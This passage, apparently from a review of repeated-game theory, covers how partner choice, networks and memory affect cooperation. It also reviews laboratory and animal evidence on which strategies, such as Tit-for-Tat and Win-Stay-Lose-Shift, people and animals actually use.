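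The option to leave also creates a new way to cheat. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) point out in *Repeated games with partner choice* that if everyone cooperates from the first round, a mutant can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner. TFT is therefore no longer an equilibrium. A cooperative equilibrium must start each partnership with one or more rounds of mutual defection, so that players don't benefit from changing partners often.

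In simulations of 100 players by Graser and colleagues, the option to leave still helped cooperation more than it harmed it. Averaged over benefits from 1 to 6 times the cost and continuation probabilities from 0.01 to 0.95, cooperation was 42 per cent higher when players could leave than when they had to stay. The researchers acknowledge that this figure depends on the range of benefits, but cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it for every combination they tried.

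Leaving a partner offers another route out of defection. In a population of defectors, mutants who leave after every round earn the same as everyone else and can spread by drift. Once they are common, a player can do better by defecting first, staying, and then cooperating with any partner who has also stayed. This route works even when partnerships seldom last long.

### Neighbours on a network

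In a network, players meet only their neighbours, and strategies spread only between neighbours. Because strategies spread locally, a player who helps a neighbour may be helping a competitor.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, studied TFT and ALLD in large populations under weak selection, with k neighbours per player. They compared four ways in which strategies spread:

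- In birth-death updating, successful players reproduce more often, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour.
- In pairwise comparison, a random player compares payoffs with one neighbour and may copy that neighbour.
- In death-birth updating, a random player dies and the neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with better odds for the more successful.
- Imitation is like death-birth updating, except that the player's own strategy also competes.

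Birth-death updating and pairwise comparison give the same conditions. The table gives the values that b/c must exceed for TFT to resist a few defectors and for TFT to take over from ALLD more often than a neutral mutant would.

| Updating | To resist ALLD | To invade ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| Random meeting | $\frac{1}{\delta}$ | $\frac{3-2\delta}{\delta}$ |
| Birth-death or pairwise comparison | $\frac{k-\delta}{(k-1)\delta}$ | $\frac{3k-(2k-1)\delta}{(k+1)\delta}$ |
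| Death-birth | $\frac{k^2-\delta}{k+(k^2-k-1)\delta}$ | $\frac{3k^2-(2k^2-2k-1)\delta}{3k+(k^2-k+1)\delta}$ |

All of these approach the conditions for random meeting as k grows. In the running example with four neighbours, they translate into the following minimum values of δ:

| | Random meeting | Birth-death or pairwise comparison | Imitation | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT resists a few defectors | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
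| TFT invades better than a neutral mutant | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| TFT does better at every share | never | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

The network helps TFT by every measure under death-birth updating and imitation. Under pairwise comparison and birth-death updating, it makes TFT slightly better at invading but worse at resisting defectors. With these two rules, a TFT player competes with the same neighbours it plays against. Under death-birth updating, the players competing for an empty place are often not neighbours, so helping a neighbour does less to strengthen a rival.

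On a network, selection can also favour TFT whatever its share of the population, which never happens when players meet at random. But the network helps TFT only a little when games are long. At δ = 0.9, TFT needs a benefit of 1.33 times the cost to invade when players meet at random. When each player has three neighbours, it needs 1.25 times the cost under birth-death updating and 1.12 times under death-birth updating.

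Having few neighbours may matter more if players get confused when they have many partners. Ohtsuki and Nowak modelled this confusion with an error rate that rises towards one half as the number of neighbours increases. If the error rate is one quarter with ten neighbours, the benefit TFT needs to invade in an infinitely repeated game under death-birth updating is 1.29 times the cost with three neighbours, 2.79 times with ten and 23.5 times with a hundred.

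These results leave out ALLC, which is usually what displaces TFT. They also leave out WSLS, but a more general rule makes it possible to include it. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* describes the effect of structure under weak selection by a single number, σ. Strategy A is favoured over strategy B if

$$\sigma\pi_{AA}+\pi_{AB}>\pi_{BA}+\sigma\pi_{BB}$$

With random meeting in a large population, σ is 1 and the rule is risk dominance. A larger σ gives more weight to what players earn from their own kind. Under death-birth updating σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1), and WSLS is favoured over ALLD in a long donation game if

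$$\frac bc>\frac{2\sigma+1}{2\sigma-1}$$

This is 3 when players meet at random, 2.38 when each has ten neighbours and 1.86 when each has four. A network can therefore partly replace the help that TFT gives WSLS in a randomly mixing population.

### Five strategies on a lattice

Under pairwise comparison, however, WSLS players on a lattice resist defectors less well. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, simulated 10,000 to a million players, each using TFT, WSLS, ALLC, ALLD or extortion. Each player on a square lattice compared its payoff with that of a random neighbour and usually copied a neighbour who had earned more.

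ALLC and extortion always died out. When b/c was high enough, including at the running example's value of 3, WSLS took over the whole lattice. As b/c fell towards 2.35, WSLS players shared the lattice with more and more defectors. Below 2.35, defectors would have eliminated WSLS if TFT players had not kept them in check. The three strategies then coexisted in a cycle, with WSLS displacing TFT, TFT displacing ALLD and ALLD displacing WSLS.

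When players meet at random, WSLS resists ALLD if b/c exceeds 2. The higher threshold on the lattice fits Ohtsuki and Nowak's result for TFT. Applied to WSLS with k neighbours, their method gives a b/c threshold of (2k − 1)/(k − 1) under pairwise comparison, or 2.33 for four neighbours. The close match with the simulations may be partly luck, since the method assumes weak selection and the simulations used strong selection. Under death-birth updating, the same method gives a threshold of only 1.63.

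Szolnoki and Perc also tested myopic best response, a rule that lets players adopt strategies none of their neighbours use. A player picks another strategy at random, calculates what it would earn against the current neighbours, and usually switches if that is more than the player earns now. WSLS still took over the square lattice when the benefit of cooperation was high enough. At lower benefits, all five strategies survived.

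In a run that started with only WSLS players and b equal to 2.25 times c, defectors emerged first. TFT players and extortioners followed, since both earn the same as defectors when surrounded by defectors. Unconditional cooperators came last, because they can earn something from extortioners but only lose to defectors. On a scale-free network, where a few players have very many neighbours, all five strategies coexisted at every benefit studied.

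Two strategies that die out under imitation survive when players can judge untried strategies. Imitation can't bring back a strategy that has disappeared from the neighbourhood, even if it would now do well there.

### Longer memory on networks

Sun and colleagues asked which kinds of strategy help cooperation on any network, instead of studying a few named rules. They compared strategies by how many rounds players remember, whether players consider their own moves as well as the other player's, and whether they respond with certainty or with some probability. Players copied their neighbours much as in death-birth updating, selection was weak and new strategies were rare. Sun and colleagues counted cooperation as having emerged if players cooperated in more than half of their moves.

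The benefit required depends on two numbers. One, τ, describes the network and equals the ratio b/c that cooperation needs when the game has only one round. The other, ℒ, describes the set of strategies, the length of the game and the error rate. Together they give

$$\frac bc>\frac{\mathcal L\tau+1}{\tau+\mathcal L}$$

whenever the right-hand side is above 1. If ℒ is above 1, repetition helps, and smaller values help more. If ℒ is infinite, repetition makes no difference, and if it is negative, repetition is harmful.

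In an infinite game without errors, ℒ is 5 for the four deterministic reactive strategies and about 2.2 for the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. This gives the following thresholds for b/c:

| Population | One round | Reactive | Memory-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, 4 neighbours | 4 | 2.33 | 1.59 |
| Large network, 10 neighbours | 10 | 3.40 | 1.89 |
| 100 players meeting at random | never | 5.26 | 2.25 |

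Remembering more rounds lowered ℒ further in infinite games without errors. It helped little in short games, because players had too little history to use. Sun and colleagues argue that this challenges the view that longer memory offers no advantage. Press and Dyson reached that view by analysing contests between two players, whereas Sun and colleagues studied which strategies spread in a population.

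### Noise, WSLS and GTFT

Two of the findings seem to contradict the usual case for WSLS and GTFT. Sun and colleagues found that reactive strategies, which ignore a player's own last move, were better for cooperation when errors were frequent. WSLS players remember that move, and their quick recovery from mistakes suggests that this is useful when errors occur. Deterministic strategies also generally did better than probabilistic ones like GTFT, whose players forgive at random.

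The disagreement over WSLS is partly about how much noise there is. Memory-one strategies did best in this study too when error rates were low and games were long, the conditions in which WSLS became known for its success. A pair of WSLS players and a pair of GTFT players with q = 1/3 cooperate equally often at a 1 per cent error rate. At 10 per cent, the WSLS pair cooperates in 75.6 per cent of moves and the GTFT pair in 78.6 per cent.

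Deterministic reactive strategies overtake deterministic memory-one strategies under heavy noise only because repetition harms the memory-one strategies. In an infinite game, any error makes ℒ infinite for the reactive strategies, so repetition has no effect on them. Frequent errors make ℒ negative for the memory-one strategies, so repetition leaves them worse off.

The same result weakens the case against GTFT. Among strategies that respond only to the other player's last move, errors remove the whole benefit of repetition if responses are deterministic, but not if they are probabilistic. GTFT was meant for this situation, and its random forgiveness helps here.

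ℒ measures the average effect of a whole set of strategies, not the success of its best member. Under weak selection, every strategy is about equally common. WSLS is one of 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, but only a tiny fraction of all probabilistic ones are close to it. A set can therefore score badly even if it contains a strategy that would do very well under stronger selection.

Stronger selection and more frequent mutation can reverse the ranking. In Nowak's large populations, which had both, players did far better when they could use intermediate probabilities than when limited to the 16 near-deterministic strategies. But those players met at random, and the benefit was never more than twice the cost, so we can't tell from the two studies which of these differences matters most.

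## What people and animals do in repeated dilemmas

The models predict which rules should spread, but it is hard to tell whether people or animals use them, because researchers see only moves and several rules often lead to the same move. Laboratory studies largely agree on when people cooperate but disagree about how many people play anything like WSLS.

### Inferring a rule from moves

A player who has cooperated throughout with a cooperative partner could be using ALLC, TFT, GTFT, WSLS or Grim Trigger, because these rules differ only after a defection. The table gives the probability of cooperating after each outcome, with the player's own move listed first.

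| Rule | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 1 | ⅓ | 1 | ⅓ |
| WSLS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim Trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TFT and WSLS differ after DC and after DD. Grim Trigger differs from WSLS only after DD and from TFT only after DC. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder note that in most experiments, most rounds end with both players cooperating or both defecting. Data on what people do after DC are therefore relatively scarce.

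Researchers can avoid the problem by asking people to choose a complete rule in advance for a computer to play. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), who reviewed the experiments on people, warn that a menu of rules may leave out one that many people would have chosen. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, add that people may pick simple rules because their payoffs are easier to work out. A single choice also settles hundreds of moves, so people face different risks than when they decide round by round.

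Another method is to estimate each person's cooperation rate after each outcome and then group people with similar rates. This can suggest distinct types where there are none. Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times. Grouping them by their share of heads always produced at least three types, with about 15, 50 and 85 per cent heads.

The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette instead start from a list of candidate rules and estimate how many people use each. Suppose that players depart from their rule with probability μ in each round. If player i makes n<sub>i</sub> decisions and m<sub>is</sub> of them contradict rule s, the estimated shares x<sub>s</sub> are those that maximise

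$$\prod_i\sum_s x_s\,(1-\mu)^{\,n_i-m_{is}}\,\mu^{\,m_{is}}$$

With μ = 0.1, a player's 30 decisions are about 530,000 times as probable under a rule that conflicts with three of them as under a rule that conflicts with nine. A few dozen informative decisions can therefore separate two rules clearly. The method's weakness is that it can assign players only to rules on its list. If the list contained only ALLD and TFT, the method would classify everyone as one or the other, even if nobody used either.

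### Pavlovian and generous students

The best-known evidence for WSLS in people is Wedekind and Milinski's *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996). They tested the prediction that WSLS does better when players move simultaneously and GTFT does better when they take turns, because two WSLS players don't return to cooperation together when taking turns.

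*In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*, a chapter of the online textbook *Frozen Evolution*, describes an experiment in which 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern played a repeated dilemma for money without knowing the theory. The students fell into two groups according to what they did after defecting against a cooperator. One group almost always cooperated in the next round, as GTFT players would, and the other almost always defected again, as WSLS players would.

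Wedekind and Milinski classified 30 per cent of the students as GTFT-like and 70 per cent as Pavlovian. The students kept to the same approach in both games. As predicted, the Pavlovian students seemed to do better in the simultaneous game, while the GTFT-like students earned more in the alternating one.

But behaviour after DC can't show that the larger group used WSLS, because Grim Trigger and ALLD players would also have defected again. The deciding case is DD, on which the accounts conflict. *Frozen Evolution* says both groups almost always followed their rule after the other outcomes too. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, object that the students rarely cooperated after mutual defection, which fits a form of Grim Trigger better.

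One of Wedekind and Milinski's own findings supports the objection. They report that Pavlovian players suffered less from defectors than the theory predicted. In the running example, a strict WSLS player loses 0.5 per round to a defector, and could lose less only by cooperating less often after mutual defection. A player who cooperated after one in ten mutual defections would lose only 0.09 per round.

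### Playing with a distraction

Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play the prisoner's dilemma either without interruption or with a turn at the card game Memory after each round. Most of the uninterrupted students were again Pavlovian, but the interruptions raised the share of GTFT-like students. Students who remained Pavlovian did worse at Memory but better in the prisoner's dilemma, so the two tasks seemed to compete for the same mental capacity.

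It is odd that WSLS is the more demanding rule, since its users need to remember only their own last move and its result. The Pavlovian students may have kept track of more than that, and Frozen Evolution reports that players in the 1996 experiment used information from several earlier rounds.

Rossetti and Hilbe doubt that the 1998 experiment's methods would meet today's standards, because everyone in the laboratory could see what each student chose. A student might have cooperated to impress the onlookers. In a more recent experiment they cite, players with light and heavy memory loads both reacted to earlier moves, but only those with a light load seemed to consider moves further back.

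The kind of distraction matters too. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) compared tasks that required people to keep revising what they held in memory with tasks that only required them to retain it. Only the revising tasks made people worse at using a strategy. This may be why the card game Memory, in which players must keep track of newly revealed cards, had an effect.

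### Many games without errors

Economists usually have people play a series of repeated games, each with a new partner, so that the players can learn from one game to the next. In an experiment published in 2011, Dal Bó and Fréchette set the probability of another round at either one half or three quarters. They estimated the shares of six rules, including WSLS, and found that ALLD and TFT accounted for most of the data.

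These games were short. When the probability of another round is one half, seven games in eight end within three rounds, so there is little opportunity to see how people react to a longer history. Even so, Dal Bó and Fréchette's later work, in which people specified their rules in advance, also gave little reason to think that people needed to remember more than one round.

The theory does better at predicting when people cooperate. Rossetti and Hilbe report that cooperation rises with the benefit of cooperating and with the probability of another round. In games without errors, a good predictor is whether TFT is risk-dominant against ALLD. In the donation game this requires

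$$\delta>\frac{2c}{b+c}$$

People are therefore less cooperative than they could be in games where cooperation is only just an equilibrium.

Backward induction predicts people's behavior poorly except in very short games. When people know a game will last only two or four rounds, they learn to defect early. In longer games they typically cooperate until three or four rounds before the end. In one online experiment, people played ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days, and cooperation still stayed high until the eighth round. Most people seem to plan to cooperate up to a certain round, but if the other player defects first, they defect for the rest of the game.

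### Games in which moves go wrong

Fudenberg and colleagues added errors to see how people deal with them. They recruited 384 people at Harvard and told them that another round would follow with probability 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In most treatments, one intended move in eight came out as its opposite. Players learned when this happened to their own move, but not when it happened to the other player's. Each player had a new partner for every game.

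| Benefit divided by cost | Error rate | Is WSLS an equilibrium? | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | no | 32% |
| 2 | 1/8 | no | 49% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | no | 61% |
| 4 | 1/8 | yes | 59% |
| 4 | 1/16 | yes | 82% |
| 4 | 0 | yes | 78% |

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, ALLD was the only equilibrium, the most common rule and the one that earned the most. At higher ratios, cooperative rules earned more. Cooperation rose most between 1.5 and 2, where it first becomes an equilibrium. TFT becomes risk-dominant only between 2 and 2.5, so risk dominance predicted cooperation less well than in games without errors.

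To find out which rules people used, Fudenberg and colleagues drew up a list of 20, partly from the players' own descriptions. Many players had written that they gave the other person the benefit of the doubt after a first defection, so the list included lenient rules, under which a player retaliates only after two or three defections.

The lenient rules were the most common cooperative ones. They included Tit-for-Two-Tats, a variant of it that retaliates twice after two defections, and versions of Grim Trigger that stop cooperating only after two or three rounds with a defection. Few people used TFT or WSLS. No rule had an estimated share above 30 per cent in any treatment, and a substantial number of people always defected even where this paid badly.

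The players' moves support the same conclusion without relying on a list of strategies. In games with errors where cooperation was still an equilibrium, people cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time right after the other player's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. About 65 per cent of people used rules that look back more than one round, compared with 28 per cent when there were no errors.

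Leniency makes sense at this error rate. Over eight rounds, a partner who always intends to cooperate will defect by accident at least once with probability 0.66, but twice in a row with probability about 0.10. A TFT player would therefore retaliate against most well-meaning partners, while a Tit-for-Two-Tats player would retaliate against few. GTFT players also forgive, but at random. People seem to prefer to count defections, which makes it easier to tell an accident from persistent defection.

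Kindness doesn't seem to be the main reason for leniency. Fudenberg and colleagues also had players divide money with a stranger and answer questions about their motives. When the payoffs strongly favoured cooperation, players' concern for others did little to explain whether they cooperated or which rule they used.

### Why so few people play WSLS

In a paper last revised in 2024, Backhaus and Breitmoser reanalysed about 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments. On average, people cooperated with a probability of about 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after either player had defected alone, and 0.1 after mutual defection, whereas WSLS always cooperates after mutual defection.

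These averages put a rough limit on the number of WSLS players. Suppose that a long game has only WSLS and ALLD players and that mistakes are rare. A WSLS player and an ALLD player both defect in half of their rounds, two WSLS players almost never do, and two ALLD players always do. If WSLS players make up a share w of the population, they make a fraction w/2 of all decisions after mutual defection. A cooperation rate of 0.1 after mutual defection would therefore mean that at most about 20 per cent of players use WSLS, and the share would be that high only if nobody else cooperated after mutual defection.

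TFT also fits the averages poorly. TFT players always cooperate after DC and never after CD, but people cooperated about equally often after both. A mixture of rules can't easily explain this. For example, if 30 per cent of people played TFT and the rest played Grim Trigger, cooperation after DC could average 0.3, but cooperation after CD would be zero.

Backhaus and Breitmoser therefore suggest that individual people randomise. They searched for the best-fitting mixture of deterministic rules in each of 32 experimental treatments, with about 10<sup>46</sup> possible combinations in all. A model with only three types of people fitted better than the best combination. Defectors almost always defect. Strong and cautious cooperators both follow a "semi-grim" rule close to (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), but strong cooperators are much more likely to cooperate in the first round. People seem confident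 about what will happen next when both players have made the same move, but unsure when their moves differed.

Longer games and better payoffs changed the proportions of the three types, but hardly changed how each type responded. The responses also weren't the best replies to how others played. Two people who used exactly the semi-grim probabilities would cooperate on only 26 per cent of moves in a long game, so the rule is not a good way to recover from mistakes.

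Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that people may avoid WSLS because cooperation resumes only after both players have defected, which makes the other player's intentions hard to read. A TFT player waits for the other to cooperate first, and that move is easier to recognise as a peace offer.

Defenders of WSLS can argue that the experiments don't reproduce the conditions under which it succeeds. Evolutionary simulations often assume rare mutation, so nearly all players use the same rule. In experiments, many rules are present at once, including ALLD, and WSLS players lose far more to defectors than TFT players do. People also have little time to learn. Fudenberg and colleagues' subjects each played about ten games, while the 1993 simulations that made WSLS famous ran for up to ten million generations.

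These are good reasons not to treat the experiments as a test of long-run evolution. But they don't support the claim that most people already play WSLS, which was rare even in the treatments where it was an equilibrium.

Another possible answer is that people use a strict version of WSLS and only occasionally cooperate after mutual defection. Such versions did well in some of Baek and colleagues' models. If a player cooperates one time in ten after mutual defection, the first difference from Grim Trigger takes ten such rounds on average to appear, and most games in these experiments are too short for that. This would fit the Pavlovian students of 1996, but it would not explain why people in the larger data set cooperated 30 per cent of the time after DC and CD, when even a strict WSLS player would defect.

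### Fairness and many partners

People also care how their payoff compares with their partner's. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs that used extortionate or generous zero-determinant strategies. Both kinds of program gave people similar financial incentives to cooperate, but people cooperated 68 per cent of the time with generous programs and only 34 per cent with extortionate ones. With generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten.

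The extortionate programs beat each human opponent, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more on average. Hilbe and colleagues attribute this to people's concern for fairness, because people facing an extortioner can get equal payoffs only by giving up the gains from cooperation. When players knew they were facing computer programs, they cooperated equally often with all of them.

Reciprocity with several partners requires people to remember who did what. In experiments that used pictures of imaginary partners, people remembered this very poorly. When researchers put the error rates from these experiments into evolutionary simulations, ALLD and Grim Trigger dominated. But people remembered much better when they had played against the partners in the pictures. They could still tell cooperators from defectors a week later, though they may not have remembered every move.

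Experiments on networks have given less support to the theory. When people had to choose the same move for all their neighbours, Rossetti and Hilbe found little evidence that cooperators formed clusters, and cooperation usually declined whatever the shape of the network. Players also seemed to ignore how much their neighbours earned, although most network models rely on players imitating successful neighbours. They responded to how many neighbours had cooperated and to their own move in the previous round.

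Players in these experiments must treat all neighbours alike, so they can't punish a defector without also hurting cooperators, which leaves little room for direct reciprocity. Cooperation was much higher when people could cut ties with defectors, even if doing so was expensive.

### Sticklebacks and rats

The most famous animal test of TFT involved sticklebacks, fish that sometimes swim towards a predator in small groups to inspect it, which is dangerous for whichever fish leads. In 1987 Manfred Milinski placed single sticklebacks in a tank near a predator, with a mirror to simulate a companion. The mirror was arranged so that the reflection either kept pace with the fish or appeared to fall behind. The fish went closer to the predator when the reflection kept pace. Milinski took this as evidence for TFT, since the fish seemed to advance with a cooperative companion and hold back with a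 defecting one.

One objection is that the fish may not face a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a fish does best by holding back while its companion inspects, and does worse by inspecting alone than if neither goes. If information about the predator is worth the risk even to a lone fish, the game is a snowdrift game. If two fish together are safe enough that joining is better than holding back, it may be a stag hunt or a harmony game. Cooperation that is only a side effect of selfish behaviour, which Brembs calls by-product mutualism, requires no reciprocity.

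The fish may also have been trying to stay near another fish. A stickleback that follows any nearby fish would go further with a reflection beside it and slow down when the reflection fell behind, as Milinski observed. Park and colleagues also list predator inspection as a case where simultaneous exchanges are unlikely, so it is unclear what would count as a round. The mirror experiment therefore can't establish that the fish were playing TFT, let alone distinguish it from GTFT or WSLS.

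Laboratory experiments with rats avoid the first objection because the researchers set the payoffs themselves. In *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation*, rats cooperated or defected by choosing between two arms of a maze. The payoffs T and R were food pellets, while P and S were pinches on the tail. The researchers made a second rat always follow TFT by placing it in the cooperating or defecting compartment.

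The rats didn't cooperate significantly in the first session, but they cooperated in 63 per cent of trials in the second. Once their behaviour was stable, the rate was 58 per cent. This suggests that rats can learn that cooperation benefits them when the partner reciprocates, though only five rats contributed to the figure. It does not show that rats use TFT, because the researchers controlled the only player that followed it.

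A simpler rule, WSLS, might explain much of the result. With these payoffs, a rat follows WSLS if it repeats a choice after food and changes it after a pinch. A rat that did this but sometimes made mistakes would cooperate with a TFT partner about half the time in a long game. The rats cooperated only slightly more often, 58 per cent of the time, so we would need to know what they did after each outcome to tell whether they were learning more than WSLS.

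Patience also matters, because an animal that cares little about later rewards gains less from a partner's future cooperation. *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence* describes an experiment with zebra finches in which impulsive birds could still cooperate but did so less often.
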